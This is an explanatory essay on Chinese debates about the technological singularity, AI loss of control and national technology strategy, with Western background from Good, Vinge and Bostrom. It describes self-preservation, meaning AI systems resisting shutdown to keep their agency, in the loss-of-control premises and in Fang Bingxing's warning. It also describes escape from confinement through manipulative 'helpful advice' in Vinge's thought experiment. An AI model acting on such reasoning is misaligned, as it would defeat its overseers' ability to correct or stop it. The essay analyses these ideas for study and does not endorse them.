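# Chinese views on the technological singularity and human control of advanced technology

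## What the singularity and loss of control mean, and how the ideas reached China

The technological singularity is a supposed point after which machines drive progress faster than people can understand or control it. Mathematicians, inventors and science-fiction writers in Britain and the United States developed the idea during the second half of the twentieth century. Chinese philosophers, novelists, scientists, company founders and officials have argued about it since at least the 2010s. They disagree over whether machines will ever surpass people and whether people could keep control if that happened. Their debate includes plenty of the optimism for which it is known outside China, but also flat denials that the singularity is possible and some warnings as dark as any in English.

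### Good, Vinge, Kurzweil and Bostrom

The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), a paper that most later writers date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement. Good opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But he thought it would be the last invention people need to make only if it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

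A simplified calculation shows why Good spoke of an explosion. Suppose the first machine takes two years to design its successor, and each successor works twice as fast as its designer. The intervals are 2, 1, ½, ¼ years and so on, and their total never exceeds four years, however many generations there are. If each improvement is instead harder to find than the last, by enough to cancel the extra speed, the intervals stop shrinking and there is no explosion. Good's reasoning alone does not settle which case holds.

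The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) popularized the term "singularity" in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. John von Neumann had already spoken of technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, but Vinge attributed it to a single cause, the creation of minds greater than ours. He wrote that once such minds drive progress, they will create still greater ones in still less time, and change will run away "beyond any hope of control". He added that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

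In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the idea a forecast date, 2045, and a happier ending. His singularity is a period of change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. In a passage quoted in MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011), he estimates that the twenty-first century will bring about twenty thousand years of progress. He expects people to merge with their machines and so share in the gains. Strictly speaking, the exponential growth he relies on contains no singularity, since a quantity that doubles every two years is still finite on every date. Kurzweil uses the word for a very steep part of the curve, while Vinge uses it for a point beyond which nobody can foresee events, so an author who accepts or rejects "the singularity" may have either in mind. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared in July 2026 that the world was now in the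 singularity, he described one continuous exponential with no decisive tipping point, which is closer to Kurzweil's meaning.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, cared less about when a superintelligence would arrive than about who would be in charge afterwards. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Humans dominate other animals because of their brains, and the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Bostrom thinks humanity's fate would depend on a superintelligence in the same way. Humans' one advantage is that they move first, and much of his book concerns whether they can use it to set up conditions they would survive.

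### The argument for loss of control

Out of this literature comes a compact argument that people could lose control of what they build:

1. Machines can surpass humans in general intelligence.
2. Their goals need not match ours. Intelligence is skill in reaching goals, and having the skill does not fix what the goals are.
3. Most goals reward keeping power and avoiding shutdown, because a system with resources is better placed to finish almost any task, and a system that someone has switched off finishes none.
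4. People could not correct a superior system later, since it would foresee their attempts and get round them.

If all four premises hold, people must get the goals of the first such system right before they let it act, or else not build it. Alignment is researchers' term for making a system's goals and conduct match what humans intend. With most technologies, people can repair their mistakes, but the fourth premise turns alignment from an ordinary engineering problem into a question of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

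The argument does not assume that a machine is hostile to people. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio put the third premise to the US Senate in 2023, testifying that a system effectively has a survival objective if its goal implies keeping its own agency. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) reproduces this testimony. Vinge supports the fourth premise with a thought experiment in which you are confined to a house, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. He argues that, over some years of your own time, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. Vinge has no more faith in rules built into the machine than in confinement, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competition would favour whoever left them out.

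The house story is good evidence that a far faster mind could escape, but the claim that it would want to rests on the third premise. Someone who rejects that premise can still accept the rest of Vinge's argument.

Vinge also thought that nobody would be able to stop developing the technology. He wrote that every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that banning it only ensures that someone else gets there first. On this view, even a government that deeply fears the technology has a reason to hurry.

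"Loss of control" is a loose term that usually refers to a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that the literature seldom defines control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, losing control of a machine is different from losing control of something people care about, such as a dependable food supply. Machines far below superintelligence can cause the second kind of loss. They also note that control is relative to a group, so one group may have it in a situation where another has lost it.

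### The Chinese vocabulary

The Chinese word for singularity is 奇点 (*qidian*), literally "strange point", a term from mathematics and astrophysics. The science journalist Yin Chuanhong (2015) explained it to readers of a Chinese scientific journal in *预言一种“深刻的变化”* ("Foretelling a 'profound change'"). He began with the function y = 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero, then described a collapsed star whose gravity not even light can escape.

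Wasil and Durgin found that the most common Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work at human level, is 通用人工智能 ("general-purpose artificial intelligence"). Existential risk is 生存风险 ("survival risk"), alignment is 对齐, the word for lining things up, and superintelligence is 超级智能.

The term "strong AI" (强人工智能) is more ambiguous. The American philosopher John Searle coined the English phrase in 1980 for the claim that a computer with the right program really has a mind. Some Chinese authors keep that sense, while others use the phrase for AGI. An author who says strong AI is impossible may therefore be denying only that machines will be conscious. None of the four premises mentions consciousness, so that denial could be correct without weakening the argument for loss of control.

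失控 (*shikong*) means "loss of control", and 可控 (*kekong*) means "controllable", the official requirement that a technology stay under control. Neither word specifies who has that control, which could be the user, the firm or the state.

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security". The sentence 人工智能必须安全, "AI must be *anquan*", can therefore mean that AI must not harm people, even by accident, or that it must withstand attackers and pose no threat to the state. Chinese regulators can use the word without choosing between these meanings. Wasil and Durgin quote a 2024 document from the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, under the English title "Security Requirements". In it the committee tells firms to treat with caution any model able to deceive humans or replicate itself, which an English reader would consider a safety matter. It also lists content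 that incites subversion of state power among the main risks, which an English reader would consider a matter of censorship.

### From Kurzweil's translation to DeepSeek

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* reached Chinese bookshops before Bostrom's work did. A reader on Douban, a popular Chinese review site, announced that the Chinese edition was out in October 2011; Yin gives March 2013 for the first edition, perhaps from a later printing. The Chinese edition replaced the English subtitle, *When Humans Transcend Biology*, with one that translates as "In 2045, when computer intelligence surpasses humans". This shifted Kurzweil's emphasis from people outgrowing their bodies with the help of machines to machines overtaking people. Even so, the early reception was full of wonder. Yin quotes Vinge's line about growth breaking through every attempt to control it, but soon moves on to praise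 from Bill Gates without asking what harm such a break might do.

The danger received attention in China in 2015, when CITIC Press published Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in Chinese. On 29 March that year Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, interviewed Bill Gates and Elon Musk at the Boao Forum, an annual gathering of politicians and executives on the island of Hainan. Musk compared AI with nuclear research, where it is easy to release energy but hard to contain it safely, and called for vastly more effort on "AI safety" than on advancing AI. Gates took the risk just as seriously and recommended Bostrom's book, according to *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* (2015), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. Liu's *Tech tycoons' take on innovation in BFA* (2015), in the state newspaper China Daily, reports Musk calling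 for "safety" and, a few words later, for "security", probably because a reporter was translating back into English the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both.

Li had a different priority. In the same month, the South China Morning Post reported, he had proposed a "China Brain" project in which the government, particularly the army, would help make the country a world leader in AI. The same audience thus heard arguments for caution and for a national push from the same stage at almost the same time.

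Only executives were discussing the question until a match of Go, a board game of Chinese origin, brought it to the general public. Many people had thought computers would need decades to master the game. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. More than 280 million people in China watched, the investor Kai-Fu Lee writes in an extract published by Asia Society, and the country "plunged into an artificial intelligence fever" overnight. Kai-Fu Lee compares the effect to that of the Soviet satellite Sputnik, which frightened the United States into the space race, though he grants that the Chinese reaction was milder.

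Later that month, six panellists discussed Kurzweil's date of 2045 in a televised debate at Boao. Four thought AI would defeat human intelligence by then or sooner, according to Boao Forum for Asia's *Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Hon Hsiao-Wuen of Microsoft and Wang Xiaochuan of the search company Sogou disagreed. They said the techniques that mastered Go work where data is available and someone can evaluate the outcome, whereas the real world is full of ill-defined questions and people set the computer's objectives. The panel again split four to two on whether machines would become conscious. When asked whether AI would one day rule humans, none of the six saw it as a competitor. Some insisted that it remain under human control, while others imagined it keeping order in the human world and protecting people from disasters, a role close to benevolent rule. Six people are too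 few to generalise from, but it is striking that most of them accepted the first premise of the Western argument without alarm about where it might lead.

In May 2017, AlphaGo played Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked Go player, at Wuzhen, near Shanghai. Ke, who was 19, lost the first of three games by a very small margin, Sixth Tone (2017) reported. Few people in China saw it live because censors had blocked the online broadcast, according to the Associated Press report *China blocks online broadcast of computer go match* (Mcdonald, 2017). Two months later, the government published a plan to catch up with American AI research by 2020 and lead the world by 2030. Axios' *Sunday's technology stories* (2017) cited the New York Times' judgement that the Go defeat had been China's Sputnik moment.

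The dates fit that story only loosely. AI first appeared in the premier's annual work report before Ke Jie's match, and Fortune (2017) traces its rise up the official agenda to the year after Lee Sedol's defeat. Two months is also very little time to write a national plan. The matches probably gave officials a vivid public reason for a plan they were already preparing.

Go players moved from dreading AI towards working with it. In MIT Technology Review's *China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future*, Qian Jianlun, who taught Go to preschool children in Wuzhen, said that in 2016 he had felt a crisis coming. A year later he was indifferent to the results and was thinking about "how to use AI to help us". This is one man's testimony about a program that could only play Go. The program could not resist shutdown or pursue goals outside the game, so people's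 comfort with it tells us little about the third and fourth premises.

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 removed that limit from the discussion. ChatGPT could write, translate and reason across subjects, and Chinese institutions now had to have a view on AGI. In 2023 the Chinese government signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement by 29 governments that mentions "unintended issues of control", and leading Chinese scientists joined Western colleagues in calling for red lines that would trigger an AI system's immediate shutdown. As early as 2020, the computer scientist Fang Bingxing had warned of systems that would defend their "right to survive" and harm people to protect themselves, which is close to the third premise. Wasil and Durgin, who collected these statements, looked only for ones that admit extreme risk, so their collection shows that some prominent people in China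 have this concern but not how common it is.

In January 2025 the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. It came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on tests of mathematics and programming. Until then, the systems that set off each round of debate had come from abroad, AlphaGo from London and ChatGPT from San Francisco, and a Chinese author could treat loss of control as a problem with foreign systems. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's goal is AGI. After R1 it was easy to imagine that China might build the first machine to surpass people and would then be responsible for keeping it under control.

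### Where the debate takes place

Philosophers publish in journals such as *Philosophical Trends* (哲学动态), where their articles are usually long and written for other philosophers. State newspapers publish the views of officials and of experts their editors trust. Much of the livelier writing appears on WeChat, a messaging app where magazines and individuals run public accounts, and on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site where engineers and students debate the same points less formally. Western arguments reach these outlets quickly. For example, the online science magazine 知识分子 ("The Intellectual") published *霍金最新演讲* (2017), the text of a video speech by the physicist Stephen Hawking to a Beijing conference. Hawking said powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. The magazine also published his answers to eight questions from Chinese scientists, investors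 and internet users.

Conferences have mattered more than one might expect, because they put foreign pessimists in front of Chinese executives. In September 2015 the World Economic Forum held a session in Dalian, *What If* (2015), on what would happen if machine intelligence advanced beyond its creators' control, with interpretation into Mandarin. According to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), his research centre at Oxford, Bostrom spoke at Tsinghua University to company heads including Pony Ma of Tencent, and then at a congress in Tianjin, apparently both in 2017. However, hosts choose such speakers, and censors willing to cut off a Go match can also suppress other material, so a view that rarely appears in Chinese newspapers may still be common in China.

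People in these places hold widely different positions. Some writers, among them an online current known as the Industrial Party (工业党), judge AI chiefly by what it does for China's recovery as a great power. Others hold that a machine has no purposes of its own and so remains a tool, however capable it becomes. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang warns that a superintelligence would end human history. Scholars who work from Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist texts ask what kind of being such a machine would be and whether humans were ever supreme among beings. Advocates of coexistence include the AI researcher Zeng Yi, who asks why a superintelligence should treat people kindly if people cannot treat other forms of life that way. Novelists and film-makers have explored most of these futures, and scientists and company founders disagree about how near any of them is. Officials promote AI while requiring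 that it stay *kekong* (controllable).

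## Technology as the means of national recovery

The most widespread optimistic view of AI in China is based on the country's history. In this account, foreign powers plundered China in the nineteenth century because it was slow to industrialise, so a country that rejects a powerful technology leaves itself open to those that adopt it. People who reason this way think hesitating over AI is more dangerous than AI itself, and they can think so without having an opinion on whether machines will surpass people.

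Selina Xu, who leads research on Chinese AI policy for the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, writes in The Ideas Letter's *The People's Republic of Techno-Optimists* (2026) that Chinese people believe their country must either conquer technology or be conquered by others who have. On her account, they do not see stopping technological change as an option.

### The Century of Humiliation

In 1839 a Qing official destroyed foreign merchants' opium at Humen, in southern China. Britain responded with a fleet that included the iron steamship *Nemesis*, and the treaty of 1842 gave Britain Hong Kong, a large indemnity and access to five ports. China later lost wars to Britain and France together and, in 1895, to Japan. Chinese schoolbooks call the years from the first Opium War to the Communist victory of 1949 the Century of Humiliation. The maxim associated with this period is 落后就要挨打, "those who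 fall behind get beaten". Zilan Qian, writing in the magazine Asterisk in 2026, traces the maxim to a remark Stalin made in 1931 and Mao Zedong adapted in 1956.

The defeat by Japan does not fit the maxim well. The Qing government had spent three decades buying and building modern weapons, and its northern fleet included two German-built battleships heavier than any ship Japan had. China still lost, and many reformers blamed the country's institutions more than its equipment.

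Liang Qichao took part in the reforms of 1898. The court crushed them within about a hundred days, and he fled to Japan. In 1902 he began writing *The Future of New China* there, which Xu calls arguably the first Chinese science-fiction novel, though Liang never finished it. In the novel, the Republic of Great China celebrates its fiftieth anniversary in Nanjing in 2062. The Queen of England and the Emperor of Japan attend, and a descendant of Confucius lectures to an audience from all over the world who all understand Chinese.

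Xu thinks Liang wanted to convince readers that science and technology mattered, and to have them see China, rather than foreign countries, as the future. But Liang's lecturer explains how democracy made China rich and strong. Later versions of the dream mostly still made China a superpower, but credited industry instead of democracy.

Science gained its special prestige from the May Fourth movement. On 4 May 1919 students in Beijing protested against the decision at Versailles to hand Germany's concessions in Shandong to Japan. That January Chen Duxiu, who later helped found the Communist Party, had written that only "Mr Democracy" and "Mr Science" could cure China's political and intellectual darkness. By 1923 the scholar Hu Shih observed that hardly anyone in China, conservative or reformer, dared to slight science in public. Liang had come close to doing so after touring Europe in the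 wake of the First World War, when he wrote that Europeans had dreamed of an all-powerful science and were now waking up, though he added that he did not consider science bankrupt.

### Marx, Deng and the productive forces

Marxism turned this faith into a theory of history. In historical materialism, the productive forces are a society's tools, machines and skills. People use them under relations of production, which determine who owns things and who gives orders. Law, government and ideas form a superstructure on top of these relations. The productive forces grow until the old relations hold them back, and then new relations replace the old ones. Marx illustrated this by saying that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill a society with the industrial capitalist. People who learn history this way tend to think that technology drives it and that those who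 resist a new productive force will lose.

Wang Xingfu, a philosopher at Fudan University, applies the theory to AI in a journal roundtable, *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思* (2025) ("Technological breakthroughs and reflections on risk in the age of AI"). Marx wrote that in every society one kind of production dominates the rest, like an ether that determines the weight of everything within it. Wang Xingfu argues that AI is the ether of our age and is already shifting power within and between nations. The theory doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since Marx expected industrial capitalism to bring misery along with progress. Optimists must also believe that the Communist Party can direct the new forces to the people's benefit. Some Marxists make a separate claim about the nature of machines, arguing that a productive force can never become a ruler.

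Deng Xiaoping turned the theory into policy. In March 1978 he told a national science conference that science and technology belong to the productive forces. That December the party moved its central task from class struggle to economic construction. The reforms that followed brought both rapid growth and mass layoffs. Qian reports that the Pearl River Delta, next to Hong Kong, grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001. Over the same decade the state let much of its old industry close or shrink, and by the end of 1999 more than 24 million people had lost jobs in state enterprises. The north-eastern province of Liaoning laid off nearly 1,700 workers a day. The economist Nie Huihua later compared the reforms to major surgery, without which the patient would have died. People who hold the recovery view tend to see the losses the same way, as necessary for the nation's survival.

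### The Industrial Party

The Industrial Party, an online movement with no membership list or programme, took this attitude furthest. The technology writer Afra Wang describes it in *First, Dig the Latrines* (2026) as a loose network of engineers, science students, military enthusiasts and amateur political theorists. Its best-known work is *The Morning Star of Lingao*, a novel that grew out of forum posts from about 2006. In it, some 500 modern Chinese people travel back to the Ming dynasty, land on the island of Hainan and build an industrial society from nothing.

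Ma Qianzu, then a structural engineer, was one of the main early contributors. He tells Wang that he first suggested digging latrines, because disease would threaten the settlers before political problems did. He also says that whoever volunteers for the dirty work ends up in charge.

The current got its name after July 2011, when a collision between two high-speed trains near Wenzhou killed forty people. Many journalists blamed the state's haste to build. Ma and others replied with statistics showing that far more people would die if the country turned from rail to private cars, though reporters would not notice deaths that happened one by one on the roads. Ma argues that humane people have to count those deaths too. This is a good argument about trains, because the damage from a train crash, however terrible, is limited, and engineers can study the wreck and repair the signals. Warnings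 about losing control of advanced technology, by contrast, concern an accident that would leave nobody able to repair anything.

Ma, who rejects the Industrial Party label, says that whoever represents the most advanced productive forces should hold state power. This principle fits AI even less well. In the novel, the travellers rule because only they can use archives five centuries ahead of their time. The local people have no rights, and Ma counts it as progress that the novel is open about this. His readers presumably picture themselves among the travellers, but if a superintelligence appeared, they would all be in the local people's position, and under his principle they would have no grounds for complaint.

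He does not appear to find the prospect comforting. Wang compares his stance on AGI to that of people in the West who fear an AI catastrophe so soon that they cannot plan for the long term. She also thinks he has become more generally disenchanted and recognizes that engineering will not solve every problem. He is therefore a poor example of optimism about AGI, even though he is one of the founding voices of China's most confident industrial movement.

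### One lifetime of improvement

For most people, the case for technology rests more on memory than on theory. Afra Wang's grandmother once walked five hours to buy a clock so that her children would get to school on time. Now she has a Xiaomi phone and often shops online, and delivery drones fly over her flat. To people with such memories, Wang writes, AI looks like "the next turn of a wheel that has only ever spun forward". The Star's *Where are China's AI doomers?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, quotes this passage to explain why Chinese people express more hope about AI in polls than Americans do.

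Xu also describes older people who once smelted steel in backyard furnaces and bought food with ration coupons, and who now watch livestreams and pay with Alipay, a phone app. Middle-aged founders told her they ate meat once a year as children and earned ten dollars a month as graduates. Qian adds that China had no high-speed railway in 2003 and 50,000 kilometres of it in 2025. Because so many upheavals have turned out well, people seem to see no need for a special theory about another one.

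The steel furnaces, though, date from the Great Leap Forward, a campaign that set China back. Mao launched it in 1958 to overtake Britain in steel production within fifteen years. Villagers melted down pots and tools into largely useless metal while crops rotted in the fields, and tens of millions died in the famine that followed. The rush to catch up in industrial output caused the disaster. The founders Xu met seem to have learned from this history. Their greatest fear is that AI will return China to poverty and chaos, and they think this could happen if the country adopts it too slowly or too fast.

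The speed of the change has also altered how China looks from abroad. In the 1990s Chinese tourists crowded into Window of the World, a Shenzhen park of miniature foreign landmarks, because few of them could afford to travel. Xu found it nearly empty, while Western visitors came to see the city around it, where drones deliver meals. "Sinofuturism" is the idea that the technological future is Chinese. The term began in Britain, and the London artist Lawrence Lek popularised it with his video essay *Sinofuturism (1839–2046 AD)*, whose dates start in the year opium was destroyed at Humen. Lek took Western stereotypes of China, such as copying, gambling and endless study, and built a future out of them. Sinofuturism remains largely an outsiders' idea, and the philosopher Yuk Hui sees some Western admirers' enthusiasm as a symptom of their worry about decline at home. Still, foreigners now come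 to China to look at the future, much as Liang imagined in 1902.

### Control by whom

People who hold this view worry mainly about losing control to other people. When the American commerce secretary Howard Lutnick spoke in 2025 of getting Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", Xu was reminded of the opium trade. The United States had already shown the danger of such dependence in 2019, when it barred American companies from selling parts to Huawei, the telecommunications firm, and pressed other countries to reject its products. Huawei survived and now makes AI chips, which is why many Chinese people regard its founder as a national hero.

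In a 2025 message on AI to the Politburo, the party's leading body, Xi Jinping called for chips and software that are 自主可控, "independent and controllable". A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford collection of expert comment, reads this as a response to an existential threat. The threat is that China falls behind and the American government gains a veto over where anyone may use advanced AI. "Controllable" here means that no foreigner can switch the system off, so a machine that nobody could switch off would also qualify.

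Xu also finds that Chinese people fear deprivation more than the loss of human agency that worries Americans. She points to iPhone assembly workers and the tens of millions of people in gig jobs, whose working hours already follow the demands of machines and algorithms. A society that has accepted this in exchange for rising incomes may be less shocked than a philosopher by the idea of machines giving orders.

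### Zhou Hongyi on the greatest risk

In March 2023, Elon Musk and hundreds of others signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause work for six months on anything more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. A day or so later, on 30 March, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the cybersecurity company 360, responded on Weibo, a social media platform. He said that he worked in security himself and firmly believed "the greatest risk to security is the lack of development", according to Global Times' *AI development ‘should not stop’, as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023). The Chinese word translated as "security" is almost certainly *anquan*, which also means "safety", so he may have meant both.

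*360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks* (Liu Yukun, 2023) reports that Zhou, the company's founder, expected large language models to bring a new industrial revolution and raise productivity, making the countries that had them more competitive. He argued that Chinese companies were two years behind GPT-4, so it was too early for them to worry about the dangers. Zhou had an interest in the outcome because his company was working on its own model.

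He also predicted that GPT-6 to GPT-8 would become conscious and might even evolve into a new species, and wrote that nobody had a definitive answer to the security problems this would bring. Jiang reported this the same day in the South China Morning Post article *Qihoo 360 founder says call by tech experts for pause in AI*. An industrial revolution is a good reason for a country to hurry, but a possible new species with unknown intentions, two to four versions away, is at least a reason to ask whether industrial revolutions are the right comparison.

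### Whether the lesson carries over

In the historical argument, AI is the latest in a series of technologies whose early adopters dominated late ones. But every earlier technology served whoever operated it. A steamship was a danger to China because British sailors operated it, and Chinese sailors could have used the same ship against Britain. If AI systems might come to act for themselves, a country that builds them faces danger from the systems as well as from other countries, and rushing can make the systems more dangerous.

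Suppose, using invented numbers, that racing lowers the chance of foreign domination from 30 to 10 per cent and raises the chance of losing control of the machines from 2 to 5 per cent. Racing then removes 20 points of one risk and adds 3 of the other, so it is the better choice only if loss of control is less than about seven times as bad as domination. Extinction would be permanent, unlike the foreign domination from which China recovered. The Opium Wars are evidence about how much racing reduces the risk of domination, but not about how much it raises the risk of losing control, because steam engines had no aims of their own. People who are sure that machines will never have aims can set the added risk at zero and still argue for racing, but Zhou cannot, because he writes of a new species.

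Defenders of the position can still make a serious argument that China's restraint would not stop anyone else. If superintelligence is uncontrollable, an American one will ruin China as surely as a Chinese one would. If it is controllable, anyone without it will be at the mercy of those who have it. China gains nothing by standing aside in either case. They can also cite the atomic bomb, which China tested in 1964 while still very poor, and which few Chinese people wish it had gone without.

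The argument's weak point is its assumption that China's pace doesn't affect anyone else's. That was nearly true in March 2023, when Chinese firms were two years behind, but much less so once DeepSeek had come close to OpenAI's best public model, because Americans make the same argument about China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who has written that the greatest risk of AI is that China wins, and Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI, who bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell President Trump that America must win "the AI War". Neither country needs a Century of Humiliation to reason this way, and each country's reasoning makes the other's seem sounder.

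Another reply seems to me stronger than the first because it does not depend on the race. National recovery needs better hospitals and factories and help for an ageing workforce, none of which requires a superintelligence. The Star reports that Chinese companies have focused on practical uses, and that a government plan of August 2025 aims for AI to reach more than 90 per cent of society by 2030. A country could lead the world in using AI without building the most dangerous machine. But not everyone in China wants to stop there. DeepSeek's stated goal is AGI, and a model good enough for a hospital may also be a step towards it.

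Zhou has since become more measured. In March 2025 he told Global Times that large models were a "double-edged sword" whose faults traditional security methods could not fix, and proposed using AI to secure AI. This adds a practical point to the defence, since people who never build such systems will have little chance to learn how to protect them. Yet China Daily's *Two sessions* (2025) reports that in the same month he asked regulators to tolerate a moderate amount of "hallucination", the confident falsehoods that models produce, for the sake of creativity. His examples concern errors and harmful content, not the harder case of a system clever enough to mislead the AI that guards it.

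### The people who pay for catching up

In 2024 taxi drivers in Wuhan protested against Baidu's driverless taxis. In a letter that circulated across the country, they described street-hailed taxis as "on the brink of extinction". Xu records that driverless cars spread to other cities despite the protest. State media compared such worries with those of the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. To a reader raised on historical materialism, the comparison implies that the drivers were resisting a change they could not stop.

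The drivers complained that Baidu had control of the cars and they had none. They did not claim that the cars would escape human control. As Chin and colleagues point out, control is relative to a group. A nation can gain control of a technology while some of its citizens lose control of their livelihoods. It is hard to judge how many people share the drivers' view. According to The Star, censors have removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, and China allows no independent trade unions, which have been among the loudest critics of AI in the West.

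Other people, mostly young, withdraw quietly by "lying flat" (躺平), which means doing the minimum at work and giving up the contest for promotion, property and marriage. Xu sees this as opting out of the state's story of progress, at a time of stagnant pay and falling house prices that few people blame on AI. Qian doubts that they really give up, because the state, society and the young people themselves keep up the pressure to compete. She borrows the anthropologist Xiang Biao's image of a lasting fear of missing the "last bus" to a decent life. People once saw learning English as that bus, and later learning to code. In 2023, more than 250,000 people paid for elementary AI courses.

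In January 2026, state media remade "New Boy", a 1999 hit in which the singer Pu Shu looks forward to a future with Windows 98 and no more suffering. The new version, "New Bot", expressed the same hope about AI and robots. Qian reports that it did not catch on, and that listeners returned to the original and left comments lamenting that such an optimistic time would never come again.

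## The argument that machines remain tools

The case for racing to adopt AI depends partly on whether machines could ever have aims of their own. Several Chinese scholars believe they could not, or at least that no singularity is in sight. Some argue from consciousness, others from Marx's account of machinery, and others from what engineers can guarantee about the systems they build.

### Consciousness

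In the year AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Zhai Zhenming and Peng Xiaoyun (2016) published *“强人工智能”将如何改变世界* ("How will 'strong AI' change the world?") in the journal 学术前沿 ("Academic Frontiers"). Zhai was a professor of philosophy at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou and Peng a doctoral student there. By strong AI they mean a machine with a conscious mind, which is Searle's sense of the phrase. Their argument has three steps:

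1. A being is more than a tool if it has intentionality, the capacity to have thoughts about things, and felt experience, such as the way a lemon tastes to you.
2. Machines built on today's principles have neither, however well they perform.
3. Such machines are therefore tools, and a tool can get out of control only in the way that an aircraft, a high-speed train, a dam or a nuclear plant can.

They say that AlphaGo "learns" only in a metaphorical sense. Such a machine might well pass the Turing test, meaning that a judge exchanging written messages with it could not tell it from a person, but they think passing would be no evidence that it has a mind. They do worry about the people who own AI, because a small group with power or capital could use it to damage other people's freedom and dignity more easily and less visibly than before. They therefore want it developed openly.

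The scholar Yu Hai used the same reasoning against a prediction by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had just told a Beijing audience that inorganic beings would gradually replace organic humans. Answering an engineer's question in the Shanghai newspaper 文汇报 (2017), Yu agreed with Harari that machines have intelligence without consciousness, but said the prediction did not hold unless they were conscious. He did not claim to know whether people could ever give a machine a "heart", but trusted that they would choose not to, since their own survival would be at stake.

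Zhai and Peng make an exception for machines built on quantum principles. In quantum mechanics, a particle has a spread of possible states until someone measures it, and then it has one. A few physicists have suggested that the observer's consciousness causes this change, and Zhai and Peng cite research on the idea. If consciousness depends on quantum events, no program could make a classical computer conscious, but a quantum machine might be. They also suggest that entanglement, a correlation between particles that persists after they move apart, could one day establish whether another being is conscious. At present people have to judge that for themselves, and Zhai and Peng write that such a test might be the real arrival of the singularity.

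This is speculative, since most physicists give consciousness no role in measurement, and entanglement alone cannot carry a message. It is also unclear why a quantum computer would qualify, because a classical computer could compute anything it can, given enough time. But the exception does limit their claim to today's kind of machine, which they think will stay a tool. They leave open what another kind might become.

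If a conscious machine did appear, Zhai and Peng would not consider it a catastrophe. They think it would deserve the same rights and dignity as a person. They argue that people who create new subjects without designing their individual characters are having children by a new method, and that children normally outlive and surpass their parents. Even if these descendants conquered us, in their view it would be one more conquest of the old by the new, and humanity would not have ended.

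The comparison with dams is the weak part of the argument. A failing dam does not react to the engineers trying to save it, but a system that pursues an objective can react to people trying to control it. AlphaGo had no wish to win, yet it blocked its opponent's plans because its search favoured whatever raised its chance of winning. If a system searched over real-world actions in the same way, and people trying to switch it off lowered its chance of success, the search would favour actions that stopped them, even if the system felt and understood nothing. A competent system may therefore not need consciousness to escape control.

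Some Chinese engineers draw the same distinction. In *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* ("Technical countermeasures for security risks of artificial general intelligence"), Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai, Duan Peiqi and colleagues (2021) use "strong AI" to mean AGI. They trace its dangers to models nobody can explain, to unreliable algorithms and hardware, and to autonomous consciousness that people cannot control. The first two problems would exist even in a machine without consciousness.

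Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment is often taken to rule out such competence, but it cannot do so because it assumes that the room's answers are perfect. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese texts and an English rule book. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and by following the rules he sends back answers as good as a native speaker's, though he cannot read Chinese. This may show that the room understands nothing, but it doesn't show that the room will perform badly. Cai and Xue, writing after Lee Sedol's defeat, nonetheless concluded from it that no AI would outperform human intelligence in the foreseeable future.

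Li Yujian (2024) argues similarly in *认知相对论* ("The theory of cognitive relativity") that belief in a near singularity misunderstands strong AI, whose core, he says, is consciousness rather than power. He may be right about the term, but Good's intelligence explosion does not depend on consciousness. Li also proposes a route to conscious machines, so he is not arguing that machines will remain tools.

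Liu Haijun (2021), a Marxist scholar at Tianjin Normal University, answers the objection about competence in *人工智能的文明作用及其发展悖论* ("The civilizing role of AI and the paradoxes of its development"). He grants that a machine can beat a human player, but argues that it does not know what it is doing, why, or what the result is worth. He asks why it would then want to enslave or exterminate anyone. He treats these as questions about consciousness, which he says arises in human society and is not part of a machine's nature.

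This is a good reply to films in which robots come to hate their makers. It is much weaker against the third premise of the argument for loss of control, according to which almost any task supplies the motive Liu asks for. To refute that premise, he would have to show that unconscious systems cannot pursue tasks persistently and flexibly, which does not follow from their not knowing what they are doing.

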